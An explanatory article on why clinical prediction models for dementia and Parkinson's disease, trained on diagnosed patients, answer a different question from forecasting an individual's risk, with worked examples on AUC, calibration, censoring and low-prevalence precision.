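# When the training objective of a medical prediction model differs from the clinical objective: cases from neurodegenerative disease

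## What a model is trained to predict and what a clinician needs to know

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a person has or will develop a disease. Researchers fit the model to the records of past patients by adjusting its internal numbers to optimize a measured quantity, called the training objective. The clinical objective is the question about a patient that a doctor needs the prediction to answer, together with the decision that depends on it. The two objectives often differ in research on neurodegenerative diseases, in which nerve cells progressively fail and die.

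Consider a healthy woman of 60 whose mother had dementia. Her own memory is fine. She wants to know whether she will develop dementia too, at about what age, and whether anything she or her doctor could do now would change that. Cohort studies can tell her something about people in general. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Lifetime risk of incident dementia and incident mild cognitive impairment*, estimated from annual examinations of older adults that a person free of dementia at 55 has a 43% chance of developing it by the age of 105, but only about a 5% chance by 75. The median age at diagnosis was 88. Her mother's illness probably puts her above that average: a first-degree relative with Alzheimer's disease doubles a person's own risk of it, according to *Uptake and effectiveness of a tailor-made online lifestyle programme*, a trial protocol that cites earlier work. (The doubling does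 not turn 43% into 86%. The 43% already averages over people with and without affected parents, and many people at high risk die of something else first.)

A typical dementia model instead estimates how closely a brain scan resembles those of people who already have Alzheimer's disease, as opposed to those of healthy volunteers. Her scan would probably resemble those of the healthy volunteers. *Family history of dementia and brain health in childhood and middle age* studied 1,259 parents with a mean age of 47 and found no significant difference in brain measurements between those who had a parent with dementia and those who did not. Only 109 of them had a parent with dementia, and most were younger than 60, so the evidence is modest. Still, "healthy" would be a correct output for her today, but it would give her almost no information about whether she will develop dementia by her eighties.

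The cases that follow come from four diseases. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. Abnormal proteins, amyloid and tau, build up in the brain, and memory is usually affected first. In Parkinson's disease, the cells that make the chemical messenger dopamine die, which causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and most patients die within a few years of the first weakness, usually because the breathing muscles fail. Huntington's disease is caused by a single inherited mutation and leads to involuntary movements and mental decline, typically from middle age. A genetic test can identify carriers decades before symptoms begin.

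All four begin before anyone notices them. In Alzheimer's disease, this pre-symptomatic phase lasts about 20 years, according to the literature reviewed in *Ten years of image analysis and machine learning competitions in dementia* (Bron, Klein and colleagues, 2021). Since the median age at diagnosis is 88, this implies that many people who will eventually have dementia show little or no sign of it at 60 that even a perfect instrument could detect. So no scan the 60-year-old could have now would remove all of her uncertainty.

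### How a model acquires its objective

The target, or label, is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to reproduce, such as a diagnosis in a clinic's files, a date of death, or a score on a memory test. The loss function converts the distance between prediction and target into a penalty, and fitting the model means making the average penalty small. For a yes-or-no target, the loss function is usually the log loss. If the model gives the event a probability p, the penalty is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. For a person who develops dementia, the penalty is 2.3 if the model predicted a 10% risk and 0.2 if it predicted 80%, using natural logarithms.

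The training sample is the set of people over whom fitting averages the loss. The sample, the target and the loss together define the training objective. After fitting, researchers apply the model to people outside the training sample and summarise its performance with an evaluation metric. The metric plays no direct part in fitting, but researchers use it to choose between candidate models, so it influences what they publish.

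The most familiar metric is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures discrimination, or how well a model ranks people who have the event above people who do not. Suppose a model gives five people risks of 30%, 20%, 12%, 8% and 5%, and those at 30% and 12% go on to develop dementia. Pairing each of these two with each of the three who stay well makes six pairs. The person who developed dementia had the higher predicted risk in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random rankings have an AUC of 0.5 on average.

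Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 20% risk to a thousand people, about two hundred of them should have the event. The model with five patients is poorly calibrated on that tiny sample, since its risks sum to 0.75 expected cases and two occurred. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a model for ovarian cancer. If all its risks were divided by 100, a woman almost certain to have cancer would be advised against major surgery, yet the AUC would not change. They add that no AUC is high enough to show, by itself, that a model is useful. A patient who asks "what are my chances?" needs a calibrated risk, which a model can fail to provide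 even when it ranks patients well.

### Four ways to miss the clinical question

The scan classifier does not match the 60-year-old's question in its outcome, timing, population or weighting of errors. Each mismatch can occur without the others, and each needs a different fix.

A model has the wrong outcome when its target is a stand-in for what the doctor wants to know. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a well-known case from the 1990s, in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained models on the records of pneumonia patients to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. A neural network predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.86. A second algorithm, which produced readable rules from the same data, learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients in the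 records did die less often, because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The labels accurately recorded deaths under the care patients received, but the doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. Doctors who used the model to allocate beds would have withheld the treatment that kept asthmatic patients alive.

Tal argues that clinicians usually care about what would happen under some fixed course of action, while records show only what did happen. Cleaning the labels cannot remove that gap. The 60-year-old wants to know what would change her future, but a model may accurately predict her risk of dementia under ordinary care without showing whether a drug or a change of habits would help. Similarly, a doctor making a diagnosis wants to know what a timely and accurate work-up would find, but a model that reproduces recorded diagnoses also reproduces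 differences in who gets referred and how promptly.

Some labels are also wrong. *Polygenic score for sleep duration in relation to the risk of Alzheimer’s*, a study of UK Biobank volunteers, cites a validation of British health records in which only 68.2% of people with an Alzheimer's code in hospital admissions records, and 50% of those with one in death records, had the disease.

Timing goes wrong when researchers train a model on measurements from a stage of the disease that the doctor's patient has not reached. The usual cause is the case-control design, in which researchers collect people who have the disease and comparable people who do not, then train a model to tell the groups apart. In *Temporal bias in case-control design*, Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) tested the consequences on childbirth, whose timing is well known. From American insurance claims for 2015, they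 took 30,000 women who gave birth and 30,000 matched women who did not. They trained one set of models on a single month of claims from three months before delivery, when the mothers' claims already showed signs of pregnancy. These models did very well on other women sampled in the same way, but they did far worse when given claims from January and asked to predict who would deliver during the year, as a real forecast would require.

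Most of the errors were missed births. Many women who delivered in October, November or December were not yet pregnant in January or had only just conceived, and the models predicted with high confidence that they would not give birth. Models trained on January claims scored between the two results and gave suitably uncertain predictions for the late deliveries. A neural network did better than logistic regression on the artificial task but worse on the realistic one, so a more complex algorithm did not solve the problem. Childbirth is an extreme case, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because its signal appears abruptly. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, and how much performance a case-control model loses will depend on how early each measurement starts to change. Features that never change, such as genes, are not affected.

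A model can also have the right target and timing but be trained on people who differ from the patients clinicians see. *Artificial intelligence for diagnostic and prognostic neuroimaging in dementia*, a systematic review of 255 studies by Borchert, Azevedo and colleagues, describes a classifier for Alzheimer's disease that reached an AUC of 0.96 in the research cohort used to train it, but 0.76 in memory clinics. Given pairs of one person with the disease and one without, the model misranked 4 in 100 in the research cohort and 24 in 100 in the clinics.

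Shifts in how common the disease is cause further errors, even in a model that ranks people just as well in the new setting. If a test detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people, 90% of its positive results are correct in a sample with equal numbers of patients and controls. In a group where 5% will have the disease, roughly the risk that Du and colleagues found up to the age of 75, only 32% of its positive results are correct.

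The log loss is 2.3 both for predicting 10% in someone who falls ill and for predicting 90% in someone who stays well, but doctors seldom regard those two mistakes as equal. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of intervening in a person who has it, and H the harm of intervening in one who does not. Intervening is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than H / (H + B). For the ovarian cancer model, Van Calster and colleagues report a common threshold of 10%, which means that the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of needless major surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so there is no single correct weighting even for one operation.

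A symmetric loss is acceptable if the model is well calibrated, because the doctor can apply her own threshold to its probabilities afterwards. Problems arise when the probabilities are poorly calibrated, or when researchers choose a model by a measure that ignores the different harms of false positives and false negatives, such as accuracy. If 5% of people will develop dementia, a model that predicts nobody will is 95% accurate. Net benefit avoids this problem by weighting false positives by the harm they do. That harm is a major concern when testing healthy people. Bron and colleagues saw no clinical reason in 2021 to screen the general population for early Alzheimer's disease, since doctors had no disease-modifying drug to offer. A treatment that works before symptoms appear would lower the threshold for acting on a prediction, and a model tuned to the old threshold would then produce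 too many false negatives.

### Survival prediction and survival analysis

Survival prediction and survival analysis are easily confused. Survival prediction estimates how long a patient will live, or how long until an equivalent of death such as permanent ventilation. Survival analysis is a family of statistical methods for the time until any event. It is named for its early use on mortality data, but the event can also be a diagnosis or a first symptom. A model of time to death in ALS and a model of time to first symptoms in a healthy mutation carrier can therefore use the same mathematics, even though they serve quite different patients. Survival analysis is close to what the 60-year-old needs, although survival prediction is not relevant to her.

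The chief advantage of survival analysis is how it handles censoring. Suppose researchers follow a group of 60-year-olds for ten years, and one of them moves abroad at 66 in good health. To train an ordinary classifier, the researchers would have to label her "yes" or "no" for dementia. "No" would be a guess, and leaving her out would waste six years of observation. Survival analysis records that her time to dementia is at least six years, so she counts among the people at risk up to 66 and drops out of the calculation after that. The UK Biobank study of sleep and Alzheimer's disease censored participants in this way at loss to follow-up, at death, at the end of the study, or at a first diagnosis of dementia that did not mention Alzheimer's disease.

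Death needs more care when the aim is to tell someone her actual chances. The person who moved abroad may yet develop dementia, whereas a person who has died will not. The standard Kaplan–Meier method treats both as censored and so, as Du and colleagues explain, overstates lifetime risk. They used the Aalen–Johansen estimator instead. At each age it multiplies the probability of still being alive and free of dementia by the rate of new dementia at that age, and then it adds up the products:

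F(t) = ∫ S(u) α(u) du, for u from 55 to t

Here S(u) is the probability of reaching age u alive and without dementia, α(u) is the rate of new diagnoses at that age, and F(t) is the risk of dementia by age t. Someone who joins a study at 76 provides no information about the risk of falling ill at 60, so she enters the calculation only from 76. The result is a risk curve for a population. To forecast one person's risk, researchers let the rate depend on her genes, blood tests or scans. They can then judge how well the model ranks people by risk using the C-index, which the oncology review *Beyond AUC* describes as an extension of the AUC to survival data.

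### What dementia researchers train their models to do

Forecasts for healthy people make up a small part of the field. Wang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Dementia Research*, searched the Web of Science for papers up to 1 September 2026 and sorted 3,223 original studies by their main aim.

| Main aim | 2000–2015 | 2016–2020 | 2021–2026 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classification | 94 | 310 | 1,370 | 1,774 (55.0%) |
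| Early detection or screening | 8 | 39 | 285 | 332 (10.3%) |
| Progression or cognitive decline | 3 | 27 | 188 | 218 (6.8%) |
| Incident (new) dementia | 0 | 11 | 83 | 94 (2.9%) |
| Conversion from mild cognitive impairment | 5 | 17 | 61 | 83 (2.6%) |
| All other aims | 32 | 104 | 586 | 722 (22.4%) |

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is measurable cognitive decline that does not yet amount to dementia. The row for incident dementia, which covers the 60-year-old's question, has 94 studies, compared with 1,774 for diagnosis. The proportions changed a little between the earliest and latest periods. Diagnostic classification fell from 66% of studies to 53%, incident dementia rose from zero to about 3%, and prediction of conversion from MCI fell from 3.5% to 2.4%.

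These figures are approximate because Wang and colleagues searched only titles and classified each paper by automatic rules from its title, abstract and keywords. "Early detection" is an especially loose category. Borchert and colleagues looked at 17 studies of early diagnosis from structural brain scans and found that some defined "early" by a low score on a standard memory and orientation test, which means the patients already had symptoms. Their own count, based on reading the papers, shows a similar pattern to Wang's. Of 255 imaging studies up to January 2021, 54 dealt with prognosis. Forty-seven of those concerned people who already had MCI, and two predicted the change from normal cognition to Alzheimer's disease.

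The time and effort needed to follow people explain much of this. A case-control study can start right away because the diagnoses are already on file, whereas waiting for healthy people to fall ill is slow even in old age. The participants in Du and colleagues' dementia analysis were 76 years old on average when they joined, and 1,339 of 4,677 developed dementia over a mean follow-up of nearly nine years, or about thirty person-years of observation for every case. A study that enrolled people at 60 would need far more, and half of the eventual diagnoses might come more than 25 years after enrollment.

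Ready-made data have the same effect. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) is a large research cohort that shares its scans, memory tests and biomarkers with outside scientists. Borchert and colleagues found it in 181 of their 255 studies (71%), and no other named dataset in more than five. Wang and colleagues found it in 771 of 3,479 publications (22.2%), compared with 197 for the next most common dataset, a collection of brain scans called OASIS. The lower share is expected because they covered every kind of data and could detect ADNI only where a paper's indexed details mention it. Almost all of ADNI's patients have Alzheimer's disease or the memory-led form of MCI, which shapes the questions researchers use the data to study.

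Yuan and colleagues suspect that journals' preference for high accuracy is a further cause. Borchert and colleagues report accuracies of up to 99.3% for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from structural scans, while studies that predicted a future diagnosis from a single round of imaging had a mean AUC of 0.79. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but a researcher choosing a project can see that diagnosis, the easier task, is likely to produce more impressive results.

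Diagnosis is still a worthwhile aim. For a patient who comes to a memory clinic with complaints, Bron and colleagues consider the current state of the disease a key question, because care and treatment depend on it. Up to 20% of people with dementia may receive the wrong diagnosis, according to Borchert and colleagues, and a correct one can take years from the first symptoms. As drugs for particular diseases arrive, a wrong diagnosis also means a wrong prescription. But the doctor has to choose between Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia, Lewy body dementia and several other causes in someone who is clearly unwell. Borchert and colleagues report finding no study in which a model had to choose among more than two such diagnoses.

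## Alzheimer's and Parkinson's classifiers trained on patients already diagnosed

In *Cross-Cohort Generalizability of Deep and Conventional Machine Learning for MRI-based Diagnosis*, Bron, Klein and colleagues (2020) trained several models to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy volunteers, then used them without further training to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment would get worse. The algorithms are no longer new, but the design is still useful because it shows how much performance a model loses when it is tested on different patients, and how much it loses when it is used to predict decline instead of detecting Alzheimer's.

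### How researchers build a patient-against-control classifier

Bron and colleagues used one structural MRI scan from each of 336 people with Alzheimer's disease and 520 controls in ADNI, the shared research cohort. The patients were about 75 years old on average and the controls about 74. Brains shrink with age, so if the age gap had been larger, a model could have scored well by detecting age instead of disease.

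Scans of different heads are hard to compare directly, so software first estimated how much grey matter, the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies, lay at each point in the brain. It then warped every brain to fit a common template, corrected the estimates for the stretching and squeezing this involved, and divided them by the volume inside the skull. Each person was then represented by a list of numbers x, one for each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), with a label y of +1 for patients and −1 for controls.

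Their simpler algorithm was a linear support vector machine (SVM). It gives each voxel a weight and adds up the results to produce a score, f(x) = w·x + b. Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x))

The left-hand term keeps the weights small, which makes the model less likely to memorise individual scans. The sum adds a penalty for every person whose score falls on the wrong side of zero or too close to it, and C sets how much those penalties count. Bron and colleagues chose C by cross-validation within the training set. They fitted the model on four fifths of the people, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had served as the test set.

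They compared the SVM with a convolutional neural network, which has 577,498 parameters and learns its own features from the image. They trained the network to minimise the log loss, and added training examples by blending pairs of scans from the same group until they had 1,000 scans of patients and 1,000 of controls. Because the two groups were then equal in size, the network could not learn how rare the disease is among the people a doctor sees.

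Bron and colleagues trained each model on 90% of the participants and tested it on the remaining 10%, across twenty random splits. The SVM had a mean AUC of 0.940 and the network 0.933. When they skipped most of the image preparation, the AUCs fell to 0.801 and 0.898, so the preparation made more difference than the choice of algorithm. The SVM relied mainly on the hippocampus, which is needed to form memories and shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease. The network's maps highlighted other regions, although it performed about as well, and the researchers drew no strong conclusions from this.

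### Why the model learns signs of established disease

The label describes each person's condition on the day of the scan. Everyone labeled "patient" had already lost enough memory or function for a doctor to diagnose them. Dadu, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction, prognosis and monitoring of neurodegeneration at biobank-scale via machine learning*, trained a similar classifier on ADNI. The people with dementia in their sample averaged 23 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and orientation, while the controls averaged 29.

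A control who is well today but will develop dementia in six years is labelled "healthy", just like someone who will never fall ill. If her scan already shows slight damage and the model gives her a 70% probability of disease, the log loss is 1.2, compared with 0.1 if it gives her 10%. Training therefore favours a low score for someone an early-warning system ought to find. A few such people among hundreds of controls will not change the model much, but nothing in the training objective rewards giving them higher scores.

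The larger problem is how the model weights its measurements. Suppose a classifier uses two independent measurements, A and B. In diagnosed patients, A differs from its healthy value by two standard deviations and B by half of one. A linear classifier that separates the groups as well as possible gives A four times the weight of B, and with normally distributed measurements its AUC is 0.93. But if A changes only around the time symptoms appear, while B has already completed its shift ten years earlier, the same classifier applied to people ten years before symptoms has an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance. B alone would give 0.64. The classifier does worse than B alone because most of the variation in its score comes from A, which has not yet begun to change.

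These numbers are invented, and real measurements are correlated, so the loss could be larger or smaller. If the same regions shrink slowly and steadily from the beginning, a classifier trained on patients will also detect early disease, but less well. Bron and colleagues' data partly show which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

### The same models, asked about the future

Bron and colleagues retrained the classifiers on all 856 Alzheimer's patients and controls, none of whom had mild cognitive impairment (MCI). They then applied the classifiers to ADNI participants with MCI, of whom 231 developed Alzheimer's disease within three years and 628 did not. They treated a high score, which meant that a person resembled the Alzheimer's patients, as a prediction that the person would develop the disease.

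They also tested both tasks on patients from the memory clinics of eight Dutch university medical centres. This group included 199 people with Alzheimer's disease and 138 with subjective cognitive decline, who worry about their memory but have no measurable impairment. Another 139 had MCI, and 48 of them later developed dementia. The AUCs below are for the fully prepared scans.

| Task | SVM, ADNI | Network, ADNI | SVM, Dutch clinics | Network, Dutch clinics |
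|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease against controls | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| MCI that progressed against MCI that did not | 0.756 | 0.742 | 0.665 | 0.702 |

The SVM's AUC fell by 0.044 when it was used for diagnosis in another country's clinics, and by 0.184, about four times as much, when it was used to predict future outcomes within its original cohort. For this model, a better match between research volunteers and clinic patients would therefore have addressed the smaller of the two drops.

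The comparison has some weaknesses. The Dutch patients with Alzheimer's disease were on average ten years older than the people they were compared with, which probably made them easier to identify. The two cohorts also used similar diagnostic criteria, which Bron and colleagues suggest is one reason the drop was small. Other classifiers, including the one that Borchert and colleagues describe, have done much worse outside their research cohort. The Dutch MCI group was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the SVM's forecast runs from 0.576 to 0.760, so it is unclear whether the model really forecasts less well there than in ADNI.

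An AUC of 0.756 is far better than chance. Many people with MCI who progress within three years probably already have considerable Alzheimer's damage, which the classifier can detect. But the SVM's accuracy on the ADNI forecast was 69.5%. Since 628 of the 859 people did not progress, predicting "no progression" for everyone would have been right 73% of the time. The model ranked people usefully, but the cut-off that separated patients from controls was wrong for this group.

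Later results are similar. Bron and colleagues cite a systematic review by Ansart and colleagues in which AUCs for predicting progression from MCI settled at about 0.75 as studies grew larger. Dadu and colleagues modelled the time from MCI to dementia using age, sex, total brain volume and genetic risk, and the model had an AUC of 0.51. Adding their classifier's score raised the AUC to 0.74, with a wide interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The classifier supplied nearly all the useful information at this stage, but performance was not clearly better than four years earlier, despite a richer set of brain measurements. Bron and colleagues expected better predictions from combining scans with memory tests, spinal fluid and genetics. Many entrants to the TADPOLE challenge, a competition to forecast the future state of ADNI participants, had such data.

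### Parkinson's disease and the diagnosis already on file

The Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI) is the counterpart to ADNI in Parkinson's research. Since 2010 it has followed patients, healthy controls and people at raised risk, collecting scans, genetic data, and the results of blood tests, spinal fluid tests and clinical examinations. One of its main aims is to understand why the disease progresses so differently between patients.

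In *Machine learning within the Parkinson's progression markers initiative* (2023), Gerraty, Provost and colleagues reviewed the 110 machine-learning papers that had used the PPMI cohort by July 2022. Fifty-five tried to predict whether a participant had Parkinson's disease. Only 26 predicted later symptoms from earlier measurements, and 13 estimated symptoms present when the measurements were taken. As Gerraty and colleagues point out, doctors already have well-validated ways of diagnosing the disease at the stage when patients enter PPMI, so a model that reproduces the diagnosis adds little.

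Dadu and colleagues trained an MRI classifier on 319 Parkinson's patients and 145 controls from the PPMI cohort. On the standard motor examination, in which a clinician rates stiffness, tremor and slowness, the patients scored 22 on average and the controls 1, with standard deviations of 9 and 2. A neurologist could tell almost all of them apart in a single appointment. The MRI classifier separated the two groups much less accurately, with an AUC of 0.63.

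Studying confirmed patients is a reasonable way to find out whether a scan or a blood test carries any trace of Parkinson's disease, because a measurement that fails in them is unlikely to work ten years earlier. But researchers then have to test the measurement on people who do not yet have a diagnosis, and few of these papers did. Gerraty and colleagues regard early diagnosis as an important goal in people with warning signs, such as a lost sense of smell or a disorder of dreaming sleep. Only one of the 26 progression papers predicted a future diagnosis of Parkinson's disease or a closely related condition, and it reported sensitivity and specificity without checking them on new data.

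The other progression papers predicted outcomes such as motor scores, memory, depression or freezing while walking. These are much closer to what a newly diagnosed patient wants to know, but the evidence that models can predict them is weak. Six of the 26 papers did not validate their predictions. In at least four others, researchers picked the most promising variables using the whole dataset before dividing it for testing, which leaks information about the test patients into the model and inflates its measured performance. One of the largest studies combined more than 17,000 genetic variants with scans, spinal fluid and clinical measures, and the biological variables explained less than 4% of the variation in how fast symptoms progressed. Another study predicted the time until patients needed treatment for their symptoms, and no biological measurement improved on the clinical examination.

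Much of this difference is hard to see because papers use the word "predict" in several senses. Gerraty and colleagues excluded 149 papers that did not meet their definition of machine learning, partly because researchers often write that one variable "predicts" another when they have only tested for an association. Among the papers that remained, "predicting Parkinson's disease" could mean inferring a diagnosis made before the scan or forecasting one made years after it. Readers can usually tell which is meant by checking whether the label dates from before or after the measurement.

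### Precision when few people are ill

A doctor who tests a healthy person needs to know how often a positive result is right. This proportion is the precision, or positive predictive value. It depends on the test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects), its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) and the prevalence of the disease:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

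The earlier test had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 90% of its positive results were correct when half the people tested were ill. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 20 will develop the disease, the same test flags 18 of the 20, along with 98 of the other 980. This means 18 of the 116 positive results are correct, or about 16%.

A positive result from this test multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, but at 2% prevalence, odds of 20 to 980 become only 180 to 980. For half of the positive results to be right at this prevalence, the test would need a specificity of about 98.2% at the same sensitivity.

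Dadu and colleagues ran a real version of this calculation in UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers who were between 40 and 69 when they joined. They scored the brain scans with the classifiers they had trained on ADNI and PPMI patients. They did not treat the classifiers' probabilities as forecasts, which would have made little sense, since 37% of the scans in the ADNI training set came from people with dementia. They converted each probability to a score and entered it into a Cox model, a common form of survival analysis:

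h(t) = h₀(t) exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is a person's rate of new diagnosis at time t, h₀(t) is a baseline rate shared by everyone, and the x's are the scan score, age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation and inherited risk, each weighted by its β. The classifier keeps its original training objective, but the weight on its output comes from a second model fitted to later diagnoses.

The scan score predicted later diagnosis. After adjustment for the other variables, a score one standard deviation higher went with 1.76 times the rate of dementia diagnosis and 2.33 times the rate of Parkinson's diagnosis. Over five years, the full model had an AUC of 0.86 for dementia and 0.89 for Parkinson's disease. The same models without the scan reached 0.84 and 0.87, so most of the discrimination came from age and the other background variables. This explains why the full Parkinson's model had an AUC of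 0.89 on healthy volunteers, although the scan classifier it included had an AUC of 0.63 on diagnosed patients. Dadu and colleagues conclude that imaging scores alone may add little.

They also report how many people the model flagged at a chosen cut-off.

| Outcome within five years | Dementia | Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and diagnosed | 52 | 38 |
| Flagged but not diagnosed | 1,178 | 1,982 |
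| Not flagged but diagnosed | 14 | 2 |
| Not flagged and not diagnosed | 3,784 | 2,974 |
| Precision, from these counts | 4.2% | 1.9% |

(Dadu and colleagues give the precision for Parkinson's disease as 3%, which does not match their own counts.)

The model flagged two-fifths of everyone, including 38 of the 40 people later diagnosed with Parkinson's. A flagged person's risk of Parkinson's was a little over twice the average. For dementia, the risk was about three times the average, but 96 in 100 flagged people still had no dementia diagnosis five years later. The Parkinson's classifier had a precision of 83% in PPMI, but that figure is a very misleading guide to screening because patients supplied three-quarters of the PPMI scans.

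More than 99% of the people whom the dementia model classified as negative had no diagnosis within five years. This figure makes a negative result seem more informative than it is, because 98.7% of the whole group also had no diagnosis in that time.

A precision of 4% can be enough for some decisions. By the threshold rule in the previous section, acting on a 4.2% risk makes sense if the benefit to someone who will develop dementia is at least 23 times the harm to someone who will not. A second, more accurate test or an invitation to join a prevention study might meet that condition, but a drug with serious side effects probably would not. The counts are also based on few cases, and some of the "false positives" may be diagnosed after the five years. But even if several times as many flagged people eventually developed dementia, most positive results would still be false.

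### A score that separated healthy people

The best evidence for training on patients comes from Zhao, Xie and colleagues, a group led by researchers at Stanford, in *Functional Connectome of Superagers Reveals Early Markers of Resilience and Vulnerability*. They compared 110 Alzheimer's patients with 180 "SuperAgers", people aged 75 or over whose memory is better than is typical in middle age. While each person lay still in the scanner, the researchers used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity, to record which brain regions had signals that rose and fell together. They then trained classifiers to use these connections to distinguish the two groups.

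The resulting score, the Alzheimer's Resilience–Vulnerability Connectome (ARC), had an AUC of 0.85 in the original 290 people. Its accuracy fell from about 80% in that sample to 71% in another 143 people, according to UA.News' *ARC indicator linked to early Alzheimer’s risk*. These results are poor by the standards of diagnostic classifiers. Labeling everyone in the original sample a SuperAger would have been correct 62% of the time. Bron and colleagues' SVM used ordinary structural scans and separated its groups far better.

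Zhao and colleagues then applied the score to 1,315 adults with no cognitive impairment, in two groups of 818 and 497. People with Alzheimer's-like and SuperAger-like scans had similar test results at the start. Over the following years (five or six in most of the datasets), the people with Alzheimer's-like scans declined faster and were more likely to develop MCI or Alzheimer's disease. Amyloid also built up faster in their brains. The classifier had never been trained on future outcomes, but its score carried information about them in people without symptoms, and this finding held in both groups.

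Age could also explain the results. The people with SuperAger-like scans were younger on average, according to ScienceAlert's *Stanford Scientists Discover Resting Brain Activity May Predict Alzheimer's*, and younger people are less likely to decline whatever their scans look like. In the one dataset where the researchers checked this, the differences in clinical ratings and test scores remained after they adjusted for age. ARC also improved predictions of who would develop MCI or Alzheimer's disease when added to age, amyloid and tau scans, and the main genetic risk factor, a gene called APOE. This is a demanding comparison because amyloid and tau scans measure the disease proteins directly. However, the researchers found no clear difference in tau build-up, so it is uncertain whether the score reflects Alzheimer's disease specifically or a broader vulnerability to decline. They also did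 not account for damage to blood vessels, which impairs memory too.

The choice of comparison group may partly explain the result. Ordinary controls in their seventies include people with unnoticed early disease. Someone whose memory at 80 is better than that of most 50-year-olds is much less likely to have it, so the "healthy" label is more accurate. Connections between regions may also change earlier than brain volume does. The study does not show which explanation is right. Training the same classifier on ordinary controls would test this directly.

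These findings concern differences between groups, and a difference between groups can be real while saying little about any one person. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 healthy older people develop MCI or dementia over six years, and that a score divides the 1,000 into equal halves, one with twice the risk of the other. About 67 of the cases would be in the high-risk half and 33 in the low-risk half. A study of this size would probably detect that difference. Yet 87% of the high-risk half would stay well, a third of the cases would come from the half that received reassuring results, and the AUC would be 0.59. (The figures are hypothetical, and the full ARC score may do better than a simple split into halves.)

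Zhao, the lead author, told ScienceAlert that larger studies still had to show that the score predicts reliably for individuals and improves clinical decisions. ConsumerAffairs similarly reports that the researchers see the score as a snapshot of risk, not a forecast of an inevitable diagnosis. The more immediate use is in recruiting for prevention trials. A trial needs a group in which enough people will decline for a drug's effect to show, so a score can help even if it is wrong about many individuals. Researchers have also used a score derived from a classifier to re-analyse the Alzheimer's drug trial AMARANTH after it ended.

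An Alzheimer's-like ARC score would give the 60-year-old whose mother had dementia some reason for concern. It would not show whether she will fall ill, and most of the follow-up so far has lasted less than seven years.

### What a diagnosis records

All of these models learn from diagnoses, which are doctors' judgements about symptoms and do not always match the disease in the brain. Bron and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, since only an examination after death could have confirmed that their patients had Alzheimer's disease. Dadu and colleagues went further and treated the ADNI patients as having dementia of the Alzheimer's type or a related kind. They note that many people have more than one of these diseases at once, which a yes-or-no label cannot express.

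Random errors in the labels make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose a fraction a of the "patients" do not have the disease and a fraction b of the "controls" do, and that these errors are unrelated to the model's score. If the model's true AUC is A, the measured AUC will be

0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

Borchert and colleagues give a range of misdiagnosis rates for dementia in general that goes up to 20%. If 20% of the patients were misdiagnosed, a perfect detector of the underlying disease would have an AUC of only 0.90 when measured against the diagnoses. If 10% of the controls also had undiagnosed disease, the AUC would be 0.85.

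Bron and colleagues' SVM reached an AUC of 0.94. Either the diagnoses in ADNI are much more accurate than that, which is plausible in a cohort with strict entry criteria and repeated examinations, or the errors are not random. A doctor may diagnose Alzheimer's in someone with another disease that shrinks the hippocampus, and a classifier may give that person a high score for the same reason. Their agreement then counts towards the model's accuracy even though both are wrong. A high AUC against clinical diagnoses therefore cannot show that a model detects Alzheimer's pathology.

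Dementia is also diagnosed late, on average 2.8 years after the first symptoms in older people and 4.4 years in younger ones, according to figures that Bron and colleagues cite. Dadu and colleagues' UK Biobank cases were diagnosed within five years of the start of follow-up, so many of them may already have had symptoms when they were scanned. Adding the scan score improved the dementia model's AUC from 0.78 to 0.81 for diagnoses within three years and from 0.89 to 0.90 for later ones. The uncertainty intervals around these figures are very wide, but the larger gain for earlier diagnoses is what one would expect from a classifier that recognises disease already well under way.

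Bron and colleagues suggest replacing the clinical label with evidence of amyloid from a brain scan or spinal fluid. This would remove many of the diagnostic errors and identify people whose disease has begun but who still feel well. However, a model trained on this label estimates whether amyloid is present, while a healthy person with amyloid wants to know when, if ever, symptoms will follow. Zhao and colleagues found that among people who already had amyloid in their brains, the ARC score still distinguished those who would decline faster from those who would decline more slowly, so the presence of amyloid alone does not determine how fast a person declines.

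## The TADPOLE challenge: forecasting diagnoses and forecasting decline

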